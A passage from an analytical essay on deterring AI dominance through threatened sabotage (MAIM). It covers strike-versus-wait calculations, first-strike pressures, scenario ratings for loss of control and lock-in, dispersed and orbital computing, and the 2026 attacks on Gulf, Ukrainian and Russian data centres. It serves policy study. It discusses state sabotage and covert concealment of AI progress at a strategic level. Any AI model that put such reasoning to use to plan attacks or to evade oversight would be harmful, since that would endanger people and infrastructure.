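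| Estimate changed | Expected loss if she waits | Expected loss if she strikes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 45 | Wait |
| Chance of war is 3%, not 10% | 30 | 24 | Strike |
| Chance of dominance is 70%, not 30% | 70 | 65 | Strike |
| Strike removes 90% of the chance of dominance, not half | 30 | 33 | Wait |
| War is no worse than dominance | 30 | 25 | Strike |

A more effective weapon makes little difference. Even a strike that was certain to succeed would only break even, because the risk of war alone subtracts 30 points. The decision depends on how likely she thinks war and dominance are, and how bad each would be. With her other estimates unchanged, she should strike if the chance of war is below 5 percent or the chance of dominance is above 60 percent.

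No intelligence service can reliably tell a 3 percent chance of nuclear war from a 10 percent one. Her estimate of the chance of dominance is hardly more reliable, and a leaked memo about a powerful unreleased model might move it from 30 percent to 70. Astria's president can't know which estimates she is using, so he might carry on, believing she would never attack, just as her advisers persuade her that she must.

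The calculation adds the two losses as if they were separate, although a nuclear war would probably end Astria's bid as well. It also includes only two options, bombing and doing nothing, when she could try covert sabotage or wait a month for better information.

### Secrecy, haste and first strikes

Waiting for better information makes sense only if she can still strike later. If Belmar's spies report that Astria will have moved its chips out of reach by summer, she has to decide in spring on whatever evidence she has.

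Astria can foresee this, so it has good reason to hide its progress and finish quickly. AI Frontiers also warns that an owner might spread false information to make itself look further behind than it is. Arnold thinks the pressure could eventually lead to a first strike, because each side fears that the other will attack if superintelligence seems near, and so decides to attack first.

A mistake could have the same result. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, imagines an owner that has begun to conceal its best work, and a rival that fires missiles at a data centre it wrongly believes is doing that work. The paper also points out that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. An owner that has never taken the threat seriously will not slow down, and its rivals may take this as defiance.

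Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these pressures come from superintelligence itself. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost all hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Sabotage gives such a country a less drastic option, and a known ladder of responses gives both sides a chance to stop. They think a secretive race between heavily fortified projects would cause more panic than one in which each side could see the other's work and interfere with it.

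War games offer a little evidence that the first act of sabotage would not lead straight to war. MIRI's essay describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both countries' programmes continued at a slower pace, and Abecassis calls the result stable. He warns that the sample is small, and players don't have to fear for their own cities.

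The strength of this objection therefore depends on the version of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer it well if governments can inspect one another's projects and have roughly agreed what would provoke a response. Governments had not made those arrangements by late 2026, and without them the threat gives each owner a reason to hide its project and speed it up.

### Sabotage compared with other strategies

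Threats of sabotage might be dangerous and still be the least dangerous policy available. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, compares a world governed by such threats with three others: an international halt to frontier AI, a race led by the US government, and light regulation much like today's. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks. One of these, "lock-in", means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

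| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Two people who openly favour a halt to AI development judge that threats of sabotage carry a lower risk of loss of control and lock-in than a national race, partly because the threats would slow development. They rate the risk of war as no lower than in a race, and higher than under light regulation. They also say they are very unsure how stable the sabotage scenario would be.

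Barnett and Scher think much depends on "breakout time", the time an owner would need to advance in secret beyond what its rivals will tolerate. If breakout takes three months and its rivals need four to notice and respond, the threat is useless. States could lengthen breakout time by dismantling some of their data centres, much as navies scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher also wonder whether sabotage can work repeatedly, since the victim learns from each attack how to prevent the next.

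*Against racing to AGI* is more favourable to deterrence. It starts from a standard model of a race between two states. Each state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. With these scores, a state should race whatever the other does. Only the order of the scores matters, not their size.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of the scores. They reduce the score for both states racing from 2 to 1, because haste makes catastrophe more likely, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead in AI might not bring dominance. A state that expects its rival to hold back now gains nothing by racing. But if it expects its rival to race, it still scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so each state needs some assurance that the other will hold back.

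Deterrence is one way to provide that assurance. The two philosophers would rather rely on cooperation, but they think deterrence deserves serious study, especially if dominance or catastrophe seemed close. It could allow time for safety research and for agreements between governments. They expect it to be temporary, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until advancing AI no longer required a giant data centre. Deterrence might also lead to nuclear war, but so might a race, and they do not claim to know which is more dangerous.

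Two of the three RAND critics have since helped develop alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the powers restrain themselves, reassure one another and become more resilient instead of threatening preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, which they hope would discourage conflict without interrupting American progress. A country that made its AI projects more resilient would weaken the threat on which MAIM depends.

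## The case that owners can harden, disperse or move computing into orbit

An owner who fears an attack can surround its data centres with air defences, bury them, spread the work over many sites, or put the chips in orbit. All four would weaken the threat behind MAIM, but they take money and time. The companies that are dispersing their computing or planning to launch it mostly want more electricity, so any protection is largely a by-product.

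### Air defence

Distance already protects many of the biggest sites. Vogt and Kollars, in their article for the Modern War Institute, expect most American and Chinese data centres to stay inside national borders, where only the most aggressive attacks would reach them. But they warn that defence planners will have to consider guarding giant campuses if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen of them. About 67 percent of new American facilities are being built in rural areas because energy is cheaper there, so defences around cities and military bases would not necessarily cover them.

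Air defence works best against an attacker with few missiles. If a system stops each missile with 90 percent probability, a campus has a 90 percent chance of escaping a single missile but only a 35 percent chance of escaping all ten in a salvo of ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The owner's position is a little better than these figures suggest, because one hit would not necessarily destroy a campus of several buildings. Interceptors still offer much more protection from an armed group with a few drones than from the United States or China, the two states MAIM is mainly about.

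A company can't buy missile defenses on the open market. It has to ask a government, which needs the same interceptors to protect its cities and troops. Each additional site would need its own defenses, so dispersing chips makes them harder to defend against air attack. Interceptors also can't stop hackers and insiders, whom Hendrycks and colleagues expect to carry out most of the sabotage.

### Burial

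Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building one on the surface. Even a finished bunker would need chillers in the open air, and power lines and fibre cables that reach the surface. An attacker who could not reach the chips might still be able to stop them from running by damaging this equipment.

Burying the computing hardware would still protect the most expensive part of the site. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study from a research organisation, puts the price of building a one-gigawatt site and running it for five years at $37.6 billion, of which computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion. With the hardware buried, an attack that would otherwise destroy the campus might only interrupt its work, and the length of the interruption would depend on how quickly the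 owner could replace the equipment outside.

Owners could also bury only a reserve of their computing. About 32,000 H100s could finish a 10^26-calculation training run in three months, and at the efficiency of Colossus 2 they would need only about 27 MW. A hall of that size would be far easier to dig and cool than a whole campus. It could finish a training run after an attack, but it could not support all the experiments that precede a training run.

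### Why training is hard to spread out

Inference is fairly easy to disperse, but training is harder because the chips have to keep agreeing on a single model.

In each step of training, groups of chips divide up a batch of text. Each group works out a gradient, which is a list of adjustments to the model's weights that would improve the model's predictions on its share of the text. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same update before starting the next batch. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so the groups training a large model must exchange an enormous amount of data at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years over typical home internet connections.

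Companies put the chips for a large training run close together. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the Ohio campus where Meta trained its Muse Wonder models. Hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, connected by miles of fibre, work as a single machine. A fault in one host computer can slow or stop the entire job. Meta had one interruption for every 47,000 hours of GPU time, which would mean one about every 28 minutes for a run on 100,000 GPUs. It still achieved more than 85 percent of the run's potential output during the first stage of training. Large training runs are therefore easy to interrupt, but their operators get a lot of practice restarting them.

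### Training across distant sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls a training run "distributed" when one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" when independent participants contribute the chips. A company or state seeking dominance would mainly be interested in distributed training, because it would keep control of the result.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example with 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power station with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together the sites would have 10 GW of power and about 3.7 million GPUs, enough to train a model with 72 trillion weights in about 100 days. To keep communication from adding more than 5 percent to the training time, the sites would have to exchange gradients within a quarter of a second after each batch, which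 would take roughly five seconds to process.

A signal would cross the 4,800 km network in 24 milliseconds. Transmitting the data would take most of the quarter-second and require connections with 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. The whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

Epoch AI still expects companies to choose single campuses while they can find enough power. Linked sites depend on connections that can fail and permits that differ from place to place, and some future training method might need more communication than a long-distance network could carry. For projects above 10 GW, Epoch AI expects companies to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Many of those sites would be as big as today's largest campuses and just as visible from space.

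Spreading a run across many sites can make it more fragile. If each of the 23 sites worked 99 percent of the time, and they failed independently, all of them would be working at once only 79 percent of the time (0.99²³ ≈ 0.79). The owner would need software that could continue the run without a failed site, so that losing an average site would reduce the run's compute by only about 4 percent.

Companies have already begun to train over long distances. Nvidia tested the approach on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has linked campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta that are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. A manager quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* calls them part of "a network of sites supporting that one job". The network also lets Microsoft move different kinds of AI work between sites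 as needed, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). But two campuses are not many, and the Atlanta campus is among the world's five largest AI sites.

### Synchronising less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to reduce the traffic between sites. Their method, DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), gives each site its own copy of the model. The sites train separately for up to 500 steps before they combine their changes, which cuts the data they exchange by a factor of about 500. They can cut it further by sending only the largest changes and rounding the numbers, while saving what they leave out to send later.

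The copies diverge between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. It roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a later version in which the sites no longer have to wait for one another. Google used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing networks can often provide. When the team deliberately shut down whole groups of chips during training, the remaining groups carried on, and the missing ones rejoined once they were running again. In simulations with frequent hardware failures, the new method achieved 88 percent of its potential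 output, compared with 27 percent for conventional training.

Google designed this method to cope with ordinary breakdowns, but the same tolerance would help an owner whose site had been bombed. Dispersing computing this way would protect it much better than Epoch AI's tightly synchronised network would. The remaining doubt is whether the method works for much larger models, since Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion weights, more than 160 times as many as Google's test model.

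Volunteers have trained a larger model, with 72 billion weights, over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, the largest decentralised one at the time. Up to 20 participants contributed in each round, most of them probably with little more than the required minimum of eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then took about 70 seconds to exchange updates compressed more than 146-fold, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time. Participants could join and leave freely, and at least 70 took part at some point.

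The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. By a common approximation, training takes six calculations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 calculations, roughly 1/200 of 10^26.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that training runs conducted over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier training, but they would need about five and a half years to catch up even if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubted that the faster growth would last, because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. A decentralised run would also be an odd route to dominance. Covenant's developers, for example, published their model's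 weights for anyone to use.

Some newer training methods are easier to disperse. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Separate machines can produce the attempts, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 machines or clusters to train its INTELLECT-2 model. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, they will need to keep less of it in one place.

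Dispersal cannot make up for a shortage of chips. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) finds that distributed training would help European countries with limited power supplies and make it easier for them to share a project, but would not give them more chips. A joint project might still be safer than a national one, because an attacker would have to confront several governments.

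An owner that successfully disperses its computing makes it harder to monitor as well as harder to destroy. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for regulating AI depend on frontier training staying in data centres that governments can find. Rivals that expected to lose track of an owner's computing would have another reason to strike early.

### Why companies want data centres in orbit

In November 2025 Google announced a plan for AI satellites, and SpaceX followed in January 2026 with a plan for up to a million. Their main argument is that solar panels produce more energy in orbit. A satellite in a "dawn-dusk" orbit follows the boundary between day and night, so it gets almost continuous sunlight. Forethought estimates that a solar panel there would produce three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth, and the owner would not need batteries for the night.

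Companies are also drawn to orbit because it can spare them delays over permits and grid connections. In many parts of the United States, a new data centre can wait up to five years to connect to the grid. One industry tracker estimated that by mid-2025 local opposition had blocked or delayed American projects worth more than $98 billion. A satellite company deals mainly with two federal agencies, and one approval can cover an entire fleet. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, likewise presents SpaceX's project as a way to avoid the physical and regulatory limits on building on the ground.

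Forethought concludes that permits and regulation are a growing nuisance on Earth but do not currently prevent companies from building. Elon Musk's AI company, for example, opened its first Memphis site in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines. The case for moving computing into orbit therefore depends mainly on cost.

### What a gigawatt in orbit would cost

In May 2026 Forethought compared the costs of three ways of building one gigawatt of compute on Earth and three ways of building it in space. Each figure covers five years, about the working life of a satellite, and includes the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware.

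| Type of site | Main assumption | Cost over five years ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, public grid | Conventional cooling | 37.6 |
| Earth, own solar and gas | No wait for the grid | 36.8 |
| Earth, own power without gas | Large batteries | 42.5 |
| Orbit, conservative | Launch at $250/kg | 48.2 |
| Orbit, median | Launch at $100/kg | 35.0 |
| Orbit, optimistic | Launch at $50/kg | 30.3 |

The median estimate puts computing in orbit at 7 percent cheaper than at a site on the public grid. But it assumes a launch price of about $100 per kilogram, and the price was about $1,500 when Forethought did its calculations. Even at $250 per kilogram, a sixth of that price, orbit would cost 28 percent more than the grid.

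The case for moving computing into orbit depends on Starship, the rocket that SpaceX is developing. Forethought assumes that each Starship costs $90 million to build and, in the early years of full reuse, $5 million to prepare for each flight. If both stages flew ten times, each flight would cost $14 million, including $9 million for construction. With a payload of 150 tonnes, that is about $93 per kilogram. By early 2026 Starship had flown 11 times and SpaceX had reused a booster, but it had not yet recovered and reflown the upper stage.

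Competing rockets are several years behind. China does not expect to fly its comparable Long March 9 until at least 2030. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, and the company has shelved its work on a reusable upper stage.

### Broken chips, heat and slow links

Nobody can replace a faulty chip in orbit. On a Meta cluster of 16,384 GPUs, hardware failed 419 times in 54 days, roughly once every three hours, and technicians kept the cluster going by swapping parts. Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre would lose 9 percent of its remaining compute every year, or about 38 percent over five years (1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38). The estimates in the table include the cost of the extra solar panels, radiators and launches needed to make up for this. Companies have too little experience in space to know whether failure rates there would be higher or lower.

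Radiation is one reason for the uncertainty. When Google exposed one of its AI chips to a proton beam, the first memory errors appeared at 2.7 times the dose that Forethought expects a shielded chip to receive over five years at an altitude of 550 km. Between 800 and 1,000 km, even shielded chips would probably begin to degrade within one or two years. SpaceX plans to use orbits between 500 and 1,002 km, according to Szondy, so its higher satellites might need thicker shielding or more frequent replacement.

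Cooling is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it as infrared light. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so slightly warmer radiators can be much smaller. After subtracting the sunlight it absorbs, a two-sided panel gets rid of 633 watts per square metre at 20°C and 866 at 40°C. At 40°C, a fleet producing a gigawatt of heat would need a little over a square kilometre of panels.

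Forethought expects radiators to make up 2 to 5 percent of the total cost, but no one has flown radiators like these on such a scale. If engineers could not improve on the International Space Station's 1990s design, radiators would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt at the median launch price, more than enough to eliminate orbit's advantage over the grid.

Communication between satellites is the limit that matters most for dominance. Today's commercial laser links carry between 1 and 100 gigabits a second over thousands of kilometres. Google hopes to reach 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits a second by flying satellites a kilometre or less apart. Even those speeds would be thousands of times slower than the connections in Epoch AI's 23-site network. Forethought concludes that orbital data centres will suit inference much better than frontier training, at least in the early years.

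Training methods that synchronise less often, such as DiLoCo, might change this. Google's four-region run needed only 2 to 5 gigabits a second between sites, which existing laser links can provide. But each site was a cluster with fast internal connections, and a single satellite carries far fewer chips. A training run in orbit would have to combine many more groups of chips, each smaller, and DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows.

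For now, an owner is therefore more likely to train its model on Earth and run it in orbit. The training campus would remain open to attack throughout the bid for dominance, so moving to orbit would reduce the owner's vulnerability mainly after the model was finished.

### How soon compute could move

Forethought describes a slow and a fast scenario for moving computing into orbit. In the slow one, SpaceX suffers many setbacks and cannot reuse Starship rapidly until mid-2030. By 2031 it has 18 Starships, which each need six days between flights. They make 1,095 launches that year and put about 4 GW of compute in orbit. Forecasters expect companies to build around 100 GW of data centres on Earth by 2030, so satellites would hold only a few percent of the total.

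In the fast scenario, SpaceX achieves rapid reuse in 2027, has at least 48 rockets by early 2028 and makes more than 10,000 launches that year. Up to 100 GW of orbital compute is operating by the end of 2030. US regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about 0.5 GW, and would have to raise that limit about 70-fold to permit 10,000.

Forethought thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of AI compute before 2030 but could receive much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s. This forecast assumes AI does not transform the economy first. If an intelligence recursion began in the next year or two, it would happen almost entirely on the ground.

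### The projects in late 2026

SpaceX has made the most regulatory progress. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites in the United States, approved SpaceX's plan for a fleet of up to a million satellites called Starmind. Each would be 70 to 75 metres long. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX has to deploy one satellite by November 2033, 10 percent of the fleet by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The company hopes to move much faster than these deadlines require, but they show how far the licence is from a working data centre.

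The Secure World Foundation, an American non-profit that studies space policy, lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centres. Five are American and need the FCC's permission. When the FCC approved SpaceX's plan, it had not yet approved any of the others. The table describes the four other leading projects as of May, according to Forethought.

| Project | Design | Progress by May 2026 |
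|---|---|---|
| Suncatcher (Google) | Satellites with Google's own AI chips, flying in tight clusters | Plan announced in November 2025; radiation tests on the ground |
| Blue Origin | A fleet of separate satellites | Plan; its New Glenn rocket first landed a booster in November 2025 |
| Starcloud (American start-up) | Eventually, a large station made of 40 MW modules | One 60 kg test satellite with an Nvidia H100, launched in 2025 |
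| Three-Body (China) | A network of computing satellites | 12 satellites in operation; ran Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit |

Starcloud and Three-Body have shown that an AI chip can work in space and that a satellite can run a modern language model, but neither has come close to the scale of a data centre. Starcloud's station would join its modules together to avoid slow laser links. This would make it better for training, but nobody has yet assembled anything like it in orbit.

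### What orbit removes and what stays on the ground

A satellite has no staff or visitors on site. Forethought argues that moving data centres into orbit would almost eliminate the threat from intruders and insiders there, which is among the hardest to deal with on Earth. The highest standard in a RAND security framework requires a facility to resist the most determined operations by leading states, and no existing facility meets it. Owners could also launch the satellites without any AI model on board and send the weights up later over an encrypted link.

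Forethought judges that an orbital data centre would be harder to steal from than one on the ground but easier to destroy, because everyone can see where it is and several states have anti-satellite weapons. On this view, an owner who moves computing into orbit would no longer be exposed to saboteurs and bombs, but would be exposed to weapons that fewer countries have.

The satellites would also depend on people and buildings on Earth, since engineers would command them from control stations and users would reach them through ground antennas. In 2022 hackers disabled thousands of modems across Europe by breaking into the ground network of the satellite company Viasat. Satellite signals can also be jammed. During Iran's 2026 jamming campaign, SpaceX's Starlink internet service lost more than 80 percent of its data packets. The company cut the loss to about 10 percent in some areas but did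 not fully restore the service.

Workers have to build the chips and assemble the satellites on the ground before launch, and an insider could tamper with them at any stage. Owners would still need factories and launch sites after the fleet was complete. If each satellite worked for about five years, a fleet of a million would need around 200,000 replacements a year.

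## What military strikes on data centres have done

Nearly all compute is still in buildings on the ground. In 2026, Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, Russia hit several in Kyiv, and Ukraine hit five in Russia. These attacks are the best evidence so far of how much damage a strike does to a data centre and how long the owner takes to recover. They are weaker evidence about MAIM, because all took place during wars that had started for other reasons.

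### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

In early March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the United States, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The count comes from *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The sites belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes a notice from that month in which AWS listed structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

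Iranian drones hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in April, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*. AWS asked its customers to move their work to other parts of the world and use any backups they had there.

On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three "availability zones" in the UAE (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). In the other two Emirati zones, engineers were still trying to recover data six months after the strikes. Most customers had already restarted elsewhere, from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

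Customers recovered much sooner than the damaged data centres. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites were still offline in mid-September, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon had no timetable for bringing them back. The company said only that it was replacing the damaged equipment and would give an update in the coming months.

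Six months is therefore the minimum replacement time in this case, but Amazon might have rebuilt faster somewhere safer. The war had not ended, and new equipment would have been exposed to the same drones. A company that lost a campus in Ohio during an important training run would have much more reason to hurry.

The strikes barely affected Amazon as a whole. AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the attacks, which put it on course for a record $169 billion a year. Amazon planned to invest $220 billion during the year, mostly in new infrastructure. An enemy would have to destroy far more than a few regional sites to restrain a company of this size.

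### Why several strikes defeated the backups

A cloud company divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. A customer who keeps copies in two or three zones can normally carry on when one zone has a fire or loses power. In Bahrain the damage affected several zones at once and, in Amazon's words, "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

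This arrangement works well as long as the zones fail for unrelated reasons. If each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of being lost in a given year, and the causes are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million (0.01³).

Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of a war in which an enemy attacks all three zones and has a 50 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of losing all three in the war is one in 800 (0.01 × 0.5³ = 0.00125), which is 1,250 times the chance of losing them by coincidence. A fourth zone in the same country would help a little, but a copy on another continent would help much more because the same enemy would probably not attack it in the same week.

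An AI company may find its data easier to protect than its chips. It can store copies of a model's weights in many countries at little cost, but it can't keep a spare campus of chips in each. The Gulf strikes are good evidence that keeping distant copies protects data. They provide much less evidence about whether an owner could quickly find replacement chips for a large training run, because the customers who moved from Bahrain needed only a small part of Amazon's worldwide capacity.

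### Investment and insurance

Gulf governments had hoped to make their region the main centre for AI outside the United States and China. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* quotes Michael Deng, a technology analyst at Bloomberg, as saying that the industry had taken physical resilience for granted and that the bet on the Gulf no longer looked like a great decision. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion site in the Middle East if a $5,000 drone could destroy it.

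The price of insuring data centres in the region has risen, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In Forethought's cost study, a one-gigawatt site on the public grid costs $37.6 billion over five years, including $25.6 billion of computing hardware. As a rough calculation, if the site had a 1 percent chance each year of losing all that hardware, an insurer would need to charge at least $256 million a year to cover expected losses. This would add 3.4 percent to the five-year cost, which an owner could probably accept.

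At a 10 percent annual risk of loss, insurance would add 34 percent to a data centre's costs. Forethought conservatively estimates that a data centre in orbit would cost 28 percent more than one on the grid, so the insurance would add more than moving to orbit. The calculation leaves out the insurer's profit and the falling value of old chips, but it suggests that an occasional drone attack would not drive data centres out of a region, whereas a war every few years might.

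Iran also threatened sites it had not hit. State media published a list of "enemy" infrastructure linked to American companies, including Amazon, Nvidia and the software company Palantir. Iran explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi whose partners include OpenAI. Its planners first imagined it covering ten square miles. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

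Tangermann wrote in September that Emirati officials were revising their plans because of the attacks, and Tom's Hardware reported that the country was considering putting data centres underground. If building underground is as slow as Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate, doing so for safety would delay the data centres by years.

Iran therefore influenced a major AI project without destroying it, which somewhat supports the idea that exposure to attack can restrain an owner. But the restraint fell mainly on the UAE, which was trying to catch up. American companies can instead put their next campus in Texas or Ohio, where Iranian drones are much less dangerous. If many of them do, the strikes will have increased the already large American share of the world's AI compute.

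### Russia and Ukraine

Russian forces began attacking data centres and other digital infrastructure in Ukraine in mid-September, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) describes two strikes on Kyiv office buildings. The first, on 25 September, damaged a data centre belonging to Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. The second, a day later, forced Cosmonova to shut down its data centre; several television channels went off the air, and some residents lost their internet connections.

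Russia's defence ministry justified the campaign by saying the data centres handled intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. A day later it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox".

Ukraine had limited the harm by moving critical data to servers in friendly European countries, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). Russian policy requires companies to keep their data inside the country, so they had no such protection when Ukraine retaliated in October. Ukraine hit three sites belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine and taxi app, then one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one that serves the social network VKontakte.

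| Date | Owner and place | Effect reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Site shut down |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out of action |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Site shut down |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | Sberbank confirmed an attack but reported normal service |
| 18 October | VKontakte, St Petersburg | VKontakte disclosed little about the damage |

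The facilities that Ukraine hit held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). After the strikes, Russians had trouble ordering taxis, reading their email and paying for things. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) quotes a user who had no money for food because all their money was in a Yandex account. The outages also affected an airport in St Petersburg, the glucose monitors that some people with diabetes wear, and taxi and delivery customers in several neighbouring countries. Arbitration courts reportedly had to postpone hearings.

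AI services, including Yandex's voice assistant, Alice, and several chatbots, stopped along with everything else, probably because they depended on the same buildings and networks as the ordinary services. A strike can evidently interrupt inference even if it destroys no AI chips.

### Why Yandex had too little spare capacity

Yandex had prepared for the loss of a data centre by regularly switching off one of its six and moving the work to the others, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*. But in four days it lost two sites completely and part of another.

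Six equal sites can survive the loss of one only if they run at no more than five-sixths of their capacity, so that the remaining five can take over all the work. If three are lost at that load, the other three can handle only 60 percent of the work. Yandex's sites were not equal and Kaluga was still partly working, so its position may have been somewhat better. Even so, after the attack on Vladimir, its cloud business went into emergency mode and advised customers to rent backup capacity from competitors.

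On the same day, the company changed its user agreement to classify drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control, for which it would not be liable. An AI developer renting compute under such terms would have to bear the cost of a strike itself or find an insurer willing to cover it.

### How Yandex recovered

Yandex said on 11 October, three days after the first strike, that access to Alice, search, maps, taxis and mail was returning, although some functions remained unavailable (Xinhua, *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks*, 2026). The payment service took longer, and Yandex could not say when it would be back to normal. By 11 November, most services were running again.

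Yandex recovered most of its data too. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that engineers had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data by 10 November. The remaining 2.84 percent, which might amount to about 100,000 terabytes, was permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. In early December the company said it had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on its consumer storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

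Replacing the equipment will take longest. Experts consulted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant estimated about six months, while most of those who spoke to the Associated Press in October expected repairs to take months, if not years. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. The strikes hurt it much more than the Gulf strikes had hurt Amazon, which lost a far smaller part of its business.

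How long a strike disrupts an owner therefore depends on whether the owner needs to restore a service or replace the equipment. Yandex's users could order taxis again within days or weeks, but the Kommersant experts estimated that the company would not finish replacing its equipment until the spring. If a state had enough compute elsewhere, a strike might stop it from using an AI system for only a few days. A strike on a training campus might disrupt its owner's work for several months, though replacing rows of tightly connected AI chips is different from replacing ordinary servers.

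The attacks also changed how owners behave. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reported that Yandex opened new availability zones at undisclosed locations and began applying backup rules by default. According to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, Russian firms started looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, which an enemy could reach only by attacking another country. Owners who had just lost data centres were hiding the replacements, although MAIM's proponents want each side to be able to see the other's data centres.

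### Whether Sberbank was better protected

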